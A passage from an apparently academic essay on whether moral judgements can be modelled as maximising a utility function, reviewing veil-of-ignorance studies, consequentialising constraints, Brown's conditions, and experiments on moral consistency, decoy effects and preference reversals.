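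That reason justifies correcting a false picture of the options, though, not making the person more impartial, less squeamish or more willing to add up lives. In the footbridge case, the woman who refuses to push already knows that five will die if she does nothing. A defender of the rational-plus-error view might say that the shove is vivid to her and the five deaths are not, and that she would change her mind if she imagined all six equally well. She might, but if she kept refusing, a full-information theorist would have to accept the refusal as part of what she values, while Harsanyi's observer would still recommend the push.

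### Putting real people behind the veil

Psychologists have tried a version of Harsanyi's exercise on ordinary people. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants in total. People in the veil condition first imagined that they were equally likely to be anyone in a dilemma and said what they would want to happen if they were purely self-interested. In the footbridge case, they considered that they would have a 5/6 chance of living if the decision-maker pushed one person to save the other five. They then read the ordinary version of the dilemma and gave a moral judgement. People in the basic control condition read only the ordinary version before judging.

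Those who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of pushing. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a decision about real money. *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes the donation experiment, in which Americans chose whether $200 would cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. The researchers carried out the choice of one randomly selected participant. The veil made people more likely to choose the Indian charity.

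The exercise also makes people think about numbers, probabilities and other points of view, any of which might have caused the shift. In an experiment with 735 people, Huang and colleagues described a self-driving car that could kill either its one passenger or nine pedestrians. A comparison group imagined having a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger, and later gave fewer utilitarian answers than people who had imagined an equal chance of being each of the ten. This comparison alone can't rule out that people stuck to their first answer, because the comparison group's odds gave them a selfish reason to protect the passenger. The researchers addressed this kind of anchoring separately and concluded that it did not explain their results.

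Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, objected that the odds in the car experiment were uneven, which gave participants a selfish reason to save the pedestrians, since they were probably pedestrians themselves. But Harsanyi's premise gives the chooser an equal chance of being each person, not of having each role, and nine of the ten people are pedestrians. The objection therefore applies to his argument as much as to the experiment. Behind his veil, self-interest favours the larger group because the chooser is more likely to belong to it.

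A later paper, *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021), also reported the effect. Participants considered whether a hospital's last ventilator should go to a 65-year-old who arrived first or a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Either patient would live to 80 if saved, so a participant with an even chance of being either one could expect 27.5 more years if the ventilator went to the younger patient and 7.5 if it went to the older. The exercise moved people towards saving the younger patient, both in a study of 414 people and in a repeat with 1,276. Older participants, who had tended to oppose giving the ventilator to the younger patient, came to favour it.

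The ventilator result is good evidence of an error in the ordinary sense, since most people would be embarrassed to learn that their view of fairness depended on their age. In the footbridge case, however, participants who refuse to push have no stake, so the exercise had no self-serving bias to remove. It may have corrected some other bias, or it may have led people to treat a question about what is permissible as one about odds.

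Other versions of the veil have shifted people's judgements in other directions. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, gave 239 Italians a third option. A self-driving car was about to hit pedestrians, and participants had even odds of being the passenger or one of three pedestrians. A utilitarian manoeuvre gave three of the four people a 99% chance of survival and the fourth 1%. A maximin manoeuvre gave everyone at least 38%. The average chance of survival across the four was 74.5% under the first manoeuvre and 52% under the second.

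When participants saw only the survival figures, 64% chose the utilitarian manoeuvre and 33% the maximin one. When they also saw which figure belonged to the passenger and which to each pedestrian, but not who they would be, the shares were 52% and 42%. Bruno and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they had designed the version with only the figures to match Rawls's thicker veil. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so practice or second thoughts could also have produced the difference. Still, at least a third of participants picked an option with a much lower average chance of survival, which Harsanyi's observer would never do if survival were all that mattered to her. Although participants had answered the two veiled versions only minutes earlier, they tended to favour themselves when the last version told them who they were. Of those who became a pedestrian whom the utilitarian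 manoeuvre would save, 72% chose it, compared with 28% of those who became the passenger it would kill.

Experiments on sharing have produced more disagreement. Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) quotes a study whose participants, while behind the veil, preferred inequality that favoured those at the top. Those who then landed at the bottom wanted more equality. By contrast, *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Participants behind the veil were more likely than others to want the assistant to prioritise the worst-off member over the group's total. Choices behind the veil evidently depend a great deal on what people are dividing and how the experimenter describes it.

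Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* (2022) that their findings support consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. Greene had been more careful in 2019, when he told Suttie that the veil of ignorance is interesting if we think it good that people promote the greater good. The experiments support only this conditional claim. A shift towards pushing counts in favour of pushing only if people judge better after the exercise than before it, which defenders of constraints deny.

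Evidence that people stand by the new judgement would help. In their own case, Weidinger and colleagues found that people who chose behind the veil were more likely to keep to their principle after they learned their position, even when it was no longer in their interest. A comparable test for the footbridge would be to ask people who had come to favour pushing whether they now saw their earlier refusal as a mistake, and to ask them again some weeks later, when the 5/6 figure was no longer fresh in their minds.

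## Whether every moral view can be written as maximising something

A defender of the rational-plus-error view can accept the woman's refusal to push, rather than treat it as an error, by ranking the outcome in which the woman shoves a man to his death below the one in which five people die. Philosophers call this consequentialising. To consequentialise a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes on which the theory permits an act exactly when no available alternative has a better outcome.

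The philosopher James Dreier described the method in 1993, which is to count whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. An "outcome" must then cover everything that would be true if the person acted, including the act itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a believer who thinks that acts are right when they accord with God's will and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which she breaks one. Lying is wrong under both theories, but under the first because it goes against God's will and under the second because it leads to a lower-ranked outcome.

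Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that the recipe works for any plausible theory, which would make the representation claim true of every plausible moral outlook. But similar recipes can recast theories in other terms. Someone could start from the Kantian view that right acts show proper respect for humanity, add that an act shows this respect exactly when it maximises pleasure, and get a Kantian theory with the same verdicts as utilitarianism. Few people would conclude that utilitarians are therefore Kantians. The existence of a matching ranking is equally weak evidence that people reach their verdicts by maximising, or that an idealised maximiser has any authority over them.

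### Turning a constraint into a ranking

Suppose Ann can prevent five murders by other people only by killing one innocent person herself, and she accepts a constraint against killing. Ranking outcomes by the total number of killings favours killing that person, which her constraint forbids, because one killing is fewer than five. Giving each killing more weight doesn't help, since the five murders are weighted more heavily too.

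The ranking has to treat Ann's own killings differently from everyone else's. One function that does so is

U(Ann) = −M × (killings by Ann) − (total deaths),

where M is the extra weight on killings that she commits. If M is 100, killing the one scores −101 and refusing scores −5, so she refuses. Each would-be murderer has his own version of the function, with the extra weight on his own killings, and he should therefore rank the same two outcomes the other way round. Such a ranking is agent-relative. It involves no contradiction, just as two parents can each reasonably care most about the safety of their own child.

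Emet argues in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that theories which derive right action from the value of outcomes need this relativity to capture such restrictions. Dougherty (2011) denies in *Agent-neutral deontology* that constraints have to be agent-relative. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends another alternative, on which people assess outcomes in the first person. Ann, for example, considers the outcome "I kill someone" and not "Ann kills someone". But that seems to move the relativity from the ranking into the outcomes.

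The function fails if the five later killings would be Ann's own. Suppose she knows that unless she kills one person today, she will give in to a gang's threats tomorrow and kill five. Killing today still scores −101, but refusing scores −505, so the function favours killing. A defender of constraints may still think that she must not kill today. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* distinguishes an outright restriction on a type of act from the goal of minimising one's own performances of it. In Ann's case, the restriction forbids killing today, while the goal favours it.

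To restore the prohibition, the ranking must also be relative to time, so that M applies only to killings Ann commits at the time of choosing. Today, killing one person scores −101 and refusing scores −5. Tomorrow, the history in which she has already killed one person scores −1 and the history in which she goes on to kill five scores −505, so her ranking of the two histories reverses. The impatient agent who planned to wait for $110 and then took the $100 showed a reversal of the same form, which researchers classed as a bias. A learner that treated every such reversal as an error would discard Ann's constraint as well as the agent's impatience.

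Some critics accept that a ranking can reproduce the verdicts but think it gives the wrong reason for them. Christopher Howard objects that, on this account, Ann would be refusing to kill out of a self-indulgent preference for clean hands, when her reason should be the value of the person she would kill. Portmore replies that respect for that person could be what gives her reason to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill. The reply is fair, but it makes the ranking depend on a prior duty to the victim, and a defender of the separate-structure view could accept it.

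Writing a constraint as a function is still useful because the function can be applied under uncertainty, which is why Seth Lazar does it. Suppose an act would certainly save five people but might kill a bystander, with probability p. Acting scores −p(M + 1) and doing nothing scores −5, so with M at 100 Ann may act if p is below about 5%. If M were 9, she could accept any risk below 50%, and if it were 999, only a risk below 0.5%. With any of these values, she may not kill one person to save five when the outcomes are certain. Her verdict on that case therefore doesn't determine how much risk she may take, and the modeller needs further judgements from her to estimate M.

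### Theories that resist

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some moral theories cannot be consequentialised at all. He lets the consequentialist define "the good" as whatever people ought to maximise, but requires a single complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds. In every choice, the permissible options must be exactly those at the top. He proves that a theory meets this requirement if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

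1. Agent neutrality: the same options are permissible for anyone who faces the same choice.
2. No dilemmas: every choice includes at least one permissible option.
3. Dominance: if A is permissible and B is wrong in one choice, B is wrong in every choice that includes A.

To show that the conditions are sufficient, we can rank B at least as high as A whenever B is permissible in a choice between the two. This ranks every pair, because there are no dilemmas. Suppose the ranking is not transitive, so that B is permissible against A, and C against B, but C is wrong against A. On a menu of all three, dominance makes C wrong because A is available. If B were permissible on this menu, C would also be wrong in a choice between only B and C. But C is permissible in that choice, so B must be wrong on the menu of three. By the same reasoning, A must be wrong too, because B is permissible against A.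 That leaves nothing permissible, which contradicts the second condition.

Ann's constraint violates agent neutrality. Given a choice between a world in which only she kills and one in which only Ben does, Ann ought to choose the second and Ben ought to choose the first. Brown thinks that agent-relative rankings abandon the idea of one thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximise. He adds that a single ranking covering everyone would have to compare Ann's position in one world with Ben's in another. Because no choice depends on such comparisons, many rankings would fit a theory equally well, and none would be *the* good.

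That matters less to an observer who wants to predict one person's verdicts, since utility functions are never unique anyway. The observer does need a separate ranking for each person she judges, but none of these rankings has to match what she hopes will happen. She might think that Abe must keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, and still hope that he breaks it, so her verdict doesn't show that she wants more broken promises.

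Dilemmas are harder to accommodate. Suppose a theory absolutely forbids violating anyone's rights, and every option someone has violates a right. All her options are then wrong, but a complete and transitive ranking of a finite list always has a top option, which maximising would permit. Dreier answers that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, so it doesn't matter if they can't be written as maximising something. Martin Peterson instead proposes a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each option ranks below another, so each is wrong. But this ranking isn't transitive, so no utility function can represent it, and it gives no protection against the money pump.

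Another way to loosen the ranking is to leave some pairs of options unranked. If the best option has to be at least as good as every alternative, neither of two incomparable options is best and both are wrong. Brown objects that "best" should mean nothing is better. He imagines promising to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and taking her to Salisbury Cathedral. If she later learns that the cathedral and Stonehenge can't be compared, she has no complaint, because no sight is more impressive than the one she saw. On this definition both incomparable options are permissible, so again there is no dilemma.

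In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen notes that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Similarly, someone who judges both of her options wrong must still choose one. An observer who took her choice as a sign of approval would misread her judgement.

Theories that permit second-best acts can violate dominance. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option with at least 80% as much total well-being as the best one available. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80, so the option worth 80 becomes permissible even though the option worth 100 is still available.

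Some consequentialists allow such freedom by using two rankings, one by the overall good and one by the good of everyone except the agent. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Suppose someone with a severe headache has one aspirin left, and a stranger has a mild headache. Taking the pill is better overall and giving it away is better for the stranger, so both are permissible. This is the right result, but consequentialists who give up the single ranking concede the point to the separate-structure view.

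### Verdicts that depend on the menu

Sen also devised the case of the polite guest who leaves the last apple in the fruit bowl. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, contrast her with a restaurant customer from the work of R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. The customer orders fish when the menu offers only fish and steak, but switches to steak when the waiter adds that the restaurant also has frog's legs and snails. In the customer's experience, only good restaurants serve these and only a good restaurant can cook steak, so the longer menu provides information about the steak. Another piece of fruit in the bowl would give the guest no information about the apple, but it would matter to her because her standard of politeness refers to what else is in the bowl.

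Standards of fairness can do this too, as in another of Luce and Raiffa's examples. An arbitrator must choose among four settlements between a landlord and a tenant, worth 10–0, 5–5, 3–7 or 0–10, with the landlord's value first. He measures each party's disappointment by how far they fall short of the most they could have got, and tries to make the larger disappointment as small as possible. He picks 5–5, which leaves each of them 5 short. If 10–0 then becomes unavailable, the most the landlord could get is 5. Now 5–5 leaves the landlord 0 short and the tenant 5 short, while 3–7 leaves them 2 and 3 short, so the arbitrator switches to 3–7. He would never have chosen 10–0, but its availability affected how much the landlord could fairly expect.

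The philosopher Frances Kamm found the same pattern in judgements about harm. Suppose a trolley is about to kill five people. Someone could save them by turning it onto a side track, where it would kill one man, or by throwing that man in front of it, which would stop it but leave him without legs. Throwing him seems wrong if it is the only way to save the five. Turning the trolley seems permissible, as in the switch case. But if both methods are available, throwing him seems permissible too, because he would rather lose his legs than his life.

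Kamm calls this secondary permissibility. In the passage Pummer quotes, she says that we may substitute an otherwise forbidden act for a permissible one when the substitute is in the best interests of the person it harms. In *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, Graham (2023) accepts this pattern but criticises Pummer's explanation of it. The pattern violates dominance, because standing by is permissible and hurling the man is wrong until turning the trolley becomes an option. Here the extra option is a good reason for the change in verdicts, whereas in a decoy effect, which can look the same in form, an irrelevant extra option sways a shopper.

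### How finely to describe an outcome

The philosopher John Broome offered a general answer in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, which frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when he can only choose between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice's preferences look circular unless we treat staying at home after turning down the mountains as a different outcome from staying at home when the mountains weren't on offer.

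To stop observers from explaining away every inconsistency this way, Broome held that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice or rudeness might make such a preference rational, but the order in which a waiter reads out two dishes does not. Likewise, throwing a man who would otherwise have been safe differs from throwing one who would otherwise have died, and almost everyone can see why that matters.

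The principle is sensible, but it cannot settle the footbridge case. Under it, pushing a man and diverting a trolley count as different outcomes only if there is good reason to care how a death comes about. The woman who refuses to push thinks there is such a reason. A utilitarian who disagrees will call her verdicts inconsistent, but that charge depends on the moral conclusion he wants to defend.

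Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura proposed a model that leaves the outcomes unchanged but has a person first remove the options that social norms forbid, then pick the best of the rest. This suits a strict constraint, since Ann could rule out killing and then do as much good as she can. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms knowingly. A guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. A penalty such as M can represent that trade-off, but removing forbidden options at the start can't.

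In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' framework, an observer decides which differences between menus matter to the person and includes only those in the description of the options. They show that if the observer treats every menu as creating new options, the person's choices logically cannot violate the consistency conditions. With fewer distinctions a violation is possible, but it could mean that the observer has not described the options as the person sees them, that the person is inconsistent, or both. They conclude that nobody can be certain that another person's choices are incoherent, because the description might have left out something she cares about. They also think it is a mistake to assume that the description must have left something out.

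A magistrate whose rulings contradict one another from week to week can still be modelled as maximising something. If each ruling's description includes its date and the alternatives she had, a function that gives 1 to every ruling she approved and 0 to every ruling she rejected fits her record perfectly. Engineers who infer rewards from behaviour encounter similar functions, which fit any behaviour. The only verdicts such a function can't fit are dilemmas, in which she rejects every option, because options that all score 0 tie for best and so all count as permissible. Since the maximising model can fit any other set of verdicts, it predicts nothing, including how she will rule next week.

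The model becomes testable when the researcher fixes the descriptions before seeing the verdicts. Suppose a researcher commits to describing Ann's options only by the number of deaths and the number of killings she would commit at the time. She refuses to kill one person to save five, but would do it to save a thousand, so M lies between 4 and 999. If she then refused to kill one to save two thousand, the model would be wrong unless the researcher added a new feature to the descriptions. Likewise, a test such as GARP can count against maximisation only if the experimenter holds the description of the options fixed.

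## Experiments on whether moral judgements are consistent

Suppose a war is nearly over, and the winning country can end it sooner by bombing the other side's cities. This would kill civilians but save soldiers in both armies. A woman judges what the country ought to do. We write each option as (civilians spared, soldiers saved), in millions. In one version of the war, her options are (2,0), (1,3) and (0,6), and she picks (2,0), which means no bombing. In another, they are (4,0), (3,1), (2,2), (1,3) and (0,5), and she picks (0,5), which means bombing until every soldier is safe.

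These two verdicts violate GARP. To see why, suppose that a function v scores the options and that she always picks one with the highest score. Suppose also that saving more of one group and no fewer of the other always raises the score.

1. She picked (2,0) when she could have had (0,6), so v(2,0) ≥ v(0,6).
2. (0,6) saves a million more soldiers than (0,5) and spares just as many civilians, so v(0,6) > v(0,5).
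3. She picked (0,5) when she could have had (2,2), so v(0,5) ≥ v(2,2).
4. (2,2) saves two million more soldiers than (2,0) and spares just as many civilians, so v(2,2) > v(2,0).

Putting the four steps together, v(2,0) would have to be greater than itself, so no such function exists.

In the first war, she let six million soldiers die to spare two million civilians, or three soldiers for each civilian. In the second war, sparing each civilian would have required only 1.25 soldiers' deaths, yet she spared no civilians. Counting deaths instead of survivors doesn't make her choices consistent, because she first preferred six million soldiers' deaths to two million civilians' deaths, and then preferred four million civilians' deaths to five million soldiers' deaths.

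GARP rules out loops like this one, of any length. If a chain of choices reveals that x is at least as good as y, no other choice may reveal that y is better than x. Without the assumption that every life counts as good, no set of choices could fail the test, because someone who thought all the outcomes equally right could pick anything without contradicting herself.

### The war experiment

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 1,745 American adults were given a set of 21 wars, including the two above. Between two and seven million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian killed saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, so bombing as much as possible always meant the fewest deaths. Participants chose the combination of civilian and soldier deaths that felt morally right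 to them. In six of the wars, they could only choose between not bombing at all and bombing as much as possible. The other fifteen also offered intermediate options, which sacrificed some civilians to save some soldiers.

Each participant judged all 21 wars under two framings, or background stories. In the baseline framing, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other framing, 845 participants were told that the civilians had supported the war, and the remaining 900 were told that the soldiers had volunteered.

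Guzmán and colleagues tested a detailed version of the mechanism claim. They propose that when moral values conflict, the mind unconsciously builds a temporary "rightness function" that scores every conceivable solution. The mind then finds the best available solution and produces a feeling that it is right. If this is correct, people should often compromise, and their compromises should be consistent with one another.

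71% of participants picked an intermediate option in at least one framing. Accidental choices can't explain this, because 85% of those who picked one in a given framing did so three or more times. Participants also wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death would save more of them.

The researchers then counted one violation of GARP for every pair of options in a loop, and one more for each option, since the loop also implies that each option is better than itself. The loop of four options above therefore produces ten violations, and a participant could make up to 152. The table compares participants' answers in the baseline framing with four kinds of simulated answers.

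| Answers in the baseline framing | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| For each war, the answer of a randomly drawn participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| A fully consistent participant's answers with one changed at random | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Consistent extreme answers with random compromises added | 39% | 62% | 3 |

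In the other two framings, 77% and 78% of participants had no violations. The overall percentages somewhat overstate how consistent people are, because 17% of participants in the baseline framing always saved all the soldiers and 14% always spared all the civilians, and neither group could have violated GARP. The participants who compromised are a better test, and they did much better than simulations that responded to the rate of trade-off between soldiers and civilians without maximising anything. They also did better than otherwise consistent people who had made a single mistake.

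This is strong evidence for the representation claim within one framing of one problem, but weaker evidence that people reach their verdicts by maximising. Guzmán and colleagues argue that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that respect GARP, and that conscious reasoning couldn't either, because a person would have to track up to 435 comparisons between options.

But a participant could have passed the test without keeping track of anything or weighing lives, by always picking the middle option on the list or, when two options shared the middle, the one that saved more soldiers. In these 21 wars, this rule always selects an option with the highest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, and breaks ties in favour of saving more soldiers, so its choices never form a loop. Few participants can have followed the rule exactly, since those who compromised chose an intermediate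 option only 58% of the time when one was available.

### Weights that change with the story

To see how much weight people gave to each group, the researchers averaged the answers to each war and fitted a function to the averages. It has a weight α on civilians and a second parameter that controls how strongly the answers respond to the price. The second parameter came out close to 2 in every framing, which makes the function approximately

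v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

where c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved. If each civilian death saved exactly one soldier, someone who maximised this function would spare a share α of the civilians. The fitted α was 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, 0.61 in the baseline framing, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. With three soldiers saved for each civilian killed, the three fitted functions recommend saving about 75%, 65% and 40% of the soldiers respectively.

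The fit is extremely close, but it describes an average across people. If some people always choose to bomb, some never do and the rest compromise, their average can look like the choices of one person with moderate weights.

The function that fits people's answers therefore changes with the framing. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because whether a soldier volunteered is a fact about the war, not a matter of wording, and many people think that consent matters. Participants' answers mostly shifted as this view suggests. When the same war was presented under both framings, 69% of participants never spared more of a group when it was willing than when it was unwilling.

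Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a new function for each framing and then discards it. However, the experiment can't distinguish this from a single permanent function that takes willingness as an input. The difference matters for the rational-plus-error view, which requires an underlying ranking that persists after the questionnaire ends.

### Greene's letter and the reply

Joshua Greene, who also worked on the veil-of-ignorance experiments, explains trolley verdicts by a conflict between emotional and reasoned responses. In 2012, he and Fiery Cushman suggested that the emotional response to harming an innocent person works like an alarm, producing an absolute demand that people can't weigh against other values. They called the idea speculative and asked for a test. Guzmán and colleagues offered the war experiment as that test, reasoning that if nobody could weigh the demand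 not to kill civilians, people would choose only the extreme options, except by mistake.

Greene objected in a letter to the journal, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny that people can...* (2023), that his theory does leave room for compromise and lets people respond to the numbers at stake. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered that he had missed their central point, which was the consistency of the compromises. Responding to the numbers is not enough to make judgements consistent, as the simulated answers with a median of 45 violations show. They added that a later version of his theory, in which people integrate emotion with an assessment of the benefits, is too vague to predict how many civilians anyone would sacrifice.

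The experiment counts heavily against the idea of an absolute alarm, at least in this dilemma. But the claim that no version of the theory could explain the results goes too far, because Greene's theory could also produce consistent compromises if he specified that emotions and benefits feed into one total score for each outcome, and that the outcome with the highest score feels right. It would then be hard to distinguish from the theory of Cosmides and colleagues. Later in 2023, replying to a different critic in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene wrote that the dual-process theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

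### A third option that should not matter

In the war experiment, the options changed because the price changed. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) kept two options fixed and changed only a third, which nobody had a good reason to want. Shops use such decoys to make another product look attractive.

In one problem, a hurricane has hit a small town. Plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people and plan B has a 30% chance of saving 33, so the expected numbers saved are almost identical, at 10 and 9.9. Each version of the question adds a third plan as a decoy. In one version, the decoy has a 40% chance of saving 22 people, which is plainly worse than A. In the other, it has a 25% chance of saving 33, which is plainly worse than B. Someone who picks A in the first version and B in the second has switched to the plan that the new decoy is worse than.

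Under Boltzmann rationality, people should sometimes switch between two options they value almost equally. Adding a third option, the decoy, shouldn't change the odds of choosing one over the other, so switches towards the option the decoy is meant to favour should be as common as switches away from it. Any lasting imbalance counts against a fixed utility function with plain noise.

Among 51 students who judged rescue plans like these, 84% of switches went towards the decoy when it was worse than its neighbour on one attribute, and 76% did when it was worse on both. With a control decoy that was worse than both A and B, 33% did. The effect was about as common as in a parallel experiment with money gambles.

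Two larger experiments used problems in which some considerations were not numerical. Participants weighed the speed of delivering an emergency drug against the pollution it would cause, the price of boots against how well the company treated its workers, and a robber's motive against the chance that he would rob again. In the first experiment, 475 people answered the two versions in separate sessions on different days. When the decoy was worse on one attribute, they switched towards it in 22% of pairs and in the opposite direction in 15%. When it was worse on both, both rates were 23%. In the second experiment, 456 people saw both versions in one sitting. They switched towards the decoy in 10% of pairs and in the opposite direction in 5% for one type of decoy, and in 9% and 4% for the other. About 80% of the pairs showed no switch, perhaps because people remembered their earlier answers.

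The effect is real but modest, and it varies between problems. Some of this variation may come from the researchers' assumptions about which options are worse. In one problem, they treated robbing a child to buy medicine for a sick parent as less excusable than robbing a child to buy it for a sick child. A participant who thinks the reverse would see the supposed decoy as the better of the two options. Hao and Lewis simulated people with varying rankings and partly reproduced the differences between problems.

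They prefer to explain the switching as resource-rational rather than irrational. On their account, someone with limited powers of calculation has two imperfect sources of information. She can estimate how good each option is overall, and she can compare options one attribute at a time, which is easier. If she can't tell whether A or B would save more people, the fact that A clearly beats another option is weak evidence that A is one of the better plans. A person who makes the best use of both sources will sometimes follow decoys, even though she has one fixed utility function.

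In the money gambles, participants who followed decoys more often chose bets with a higher expected value, as this explanation predicts. Hao and Lewis found no such relationship for the rescue plans, possibly because nearly everyone already did about as well as they could. The explanation also fits the rescue plans much better than it fits the robbers. There is a correct answer to how many people a plan would save on average, and a person may struggle to work it out. It is less clear what she would be trying to calculate when she compares a robber's love for his child with his chance of reoffending.

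### Asking the same question in different ways

Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking a question yield the same ranking. Researchers commonly test it using three formats. In choice tasks, participants say which of two options is better. In rating tasks, they give each option a score. In matching tasks, they fill in a missing number to make the two options equally good.

Suppose treatment A saves 84% of cancer patients but leaves them with painful sores, while treatment B saves 80% and prevents the sores. Someone says that funding B is more ethical. When A's survival rate is left blank, she says that 82% would make the two options equally ethical. This implies that funding A is more ethical at 84%, which contradicts her first answer.

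*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) reports three studies of such trade-offs with 500 people in total. In the first, people who filled in the missing number favoured the treatment with the higher survival rate in 85% of cases, compared with 60% for those who chose or rated (57% for choice and 62% for rating).

The size of that gap is uncertain because the researchers excluded 102 of the 251 participants for failing a check in which one treatment was better in every respect. Most of those excluded had been assigned to the matching format. Only about 45 of the roughly 109 people in that format were left, and they may have been unusually comfortable with numbers. The second study, with 138 students, is more convincing because the same people answered in both formats, at least 13 days apart. The reversal appeared again. In the third study,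 people gave survival more priority when they rated two treatments side by side than when they rated them one after another.

The same group had earlier found these patterns in sacrificial dilemmas. In *Moral preference reversals* (2024), Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 people. The studies compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person through an intervening mechanism to save a few. People judged the direct killing worse when rating the acts separately, but better when rating them side by side. They also favoured the direct killing more often in matching tasks than in choice or rating tasks. In the final study, people who trusted their intuitions more were more prone to such reversals.

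One explanation is that a number such as 84% is hard to evaluate alone, whereas painful sores or a direct killing make an impression without any comparison. Matching and side-by-side questions draw attention to the numbers. But matching also assumes that some number would make the two acts equally good, which a defender of the separate-structure view would reject. If someone thinks that direct killing is wrong however many people it saves, any number she gives will misrepresent her view.

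Ratings of different acts by different people are also hard to compare, because people may use the scale differently. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* by asking participants to make choices in two versions of the trolley problem. In one, flipping a switch diverts the trolley, killing one worker and saving three. In the other, flipping a switch opens a trapdoor and drops a large man into the trolley's path, killing him and saving five. A third group faced both emergencies at once, with time to flip at most one switch.

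When each option was offered alone, 75.5% of people chose to divert the trolley and 41% chose to drop the man. When both options were offered together, 45% chose to drop the man, 18.1% chose to divert the trolley and 37.2% chose to do nothing.

The fall from 75.5% to 18.1% is larger than fixed rankings can explain. Some fall is compatible with fixed rankings, since a person who would divert the trolley might think it better still to drop the man and save five. But at most 41% of people ranked dropping the man above doing nothing, so at least 34.5% (75.5% minus 41%) must have ranked diverting first, doing nothing second and dropping the man last. Anyone with that ranking should divert the trolley when all three options are available, but only 18.1% did. The same calculation gives a similar gap in the second experiment, whether the researchers asked what people would do or what people should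 do.

The share of participants who did nothing rose from 24.5% to 37.2%, even though doing nothing leaves all eight people to die. A defender of fixed rankings could reply that the situation has changed, because diverting the trolley now means leaving five people to die on the other track. That might be a reason to drop the man instead, but it is no reason to do nothing. The rise was only marginally significant in the first experiment, but it was clearer when the researchers pooled the two versions of the second.

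Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that people who see both cases together look for a principle they can state. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, and each treats the two cases alike. To justify diverting but not dropping, people would need a principle that allows foreseen harm but forbids harm used as a means, which is hard to put into words. When participants who had chosen to do nothing had to name a second choice, most chose to drop the man. In a third experiment, people who rated the acts separately judged diverting more moral, while those who compared them directly leaned slightly towards dropping.

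### What the results count against

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the war experiment, the layout and the kinds of lives at stake stayed the same for 21 questions, as did the background story within each framing. A participant who settled on some weights at the first question, for whatever reason, would pass GARP by keeping to them. The other researchers changed something that should not affect a fixed ranking, such as a decoy or the form of the question, and a minority of the answers changed with it. People can therefore make consistent trade-offs within a problem without making the same trade-offs in every problem.

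For the representation claim, this means that one function can describe most people's verdicts within a fixed problem, but not all their verdicts when the menu or question format changes. Describing the options in more detail would restore the fit, but it would also make the claim untestable.

A defender of the rational-plus-error view can accept the reversals, since she expects people to make mistakes, but she can't treat the mistakes as random noise because they go in predictable directions. The decoy effects are the easiest for her to explain. Nearly everyone agrees that a decoy should make no difference, and the resource-rational explanation shows how someone with a stable utility function could still be swayed by one. The medical judgements are harder. If matching and choice are really two ways of asking the same question, at least one of the answers is wrong, but the reversal doesn't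 show which. Favouring survival in 85% of cases might reflect people's considered priorities or too much attention to whichever number is missing. Landy and colleagues favour a more radical reading, that people at least sometimes construct their moral judgements while answering, in which case there may be no earlier ranking for any format to reveal. Their results fit that reading, but they also fit a stable ranking that every format distorts in its own way.

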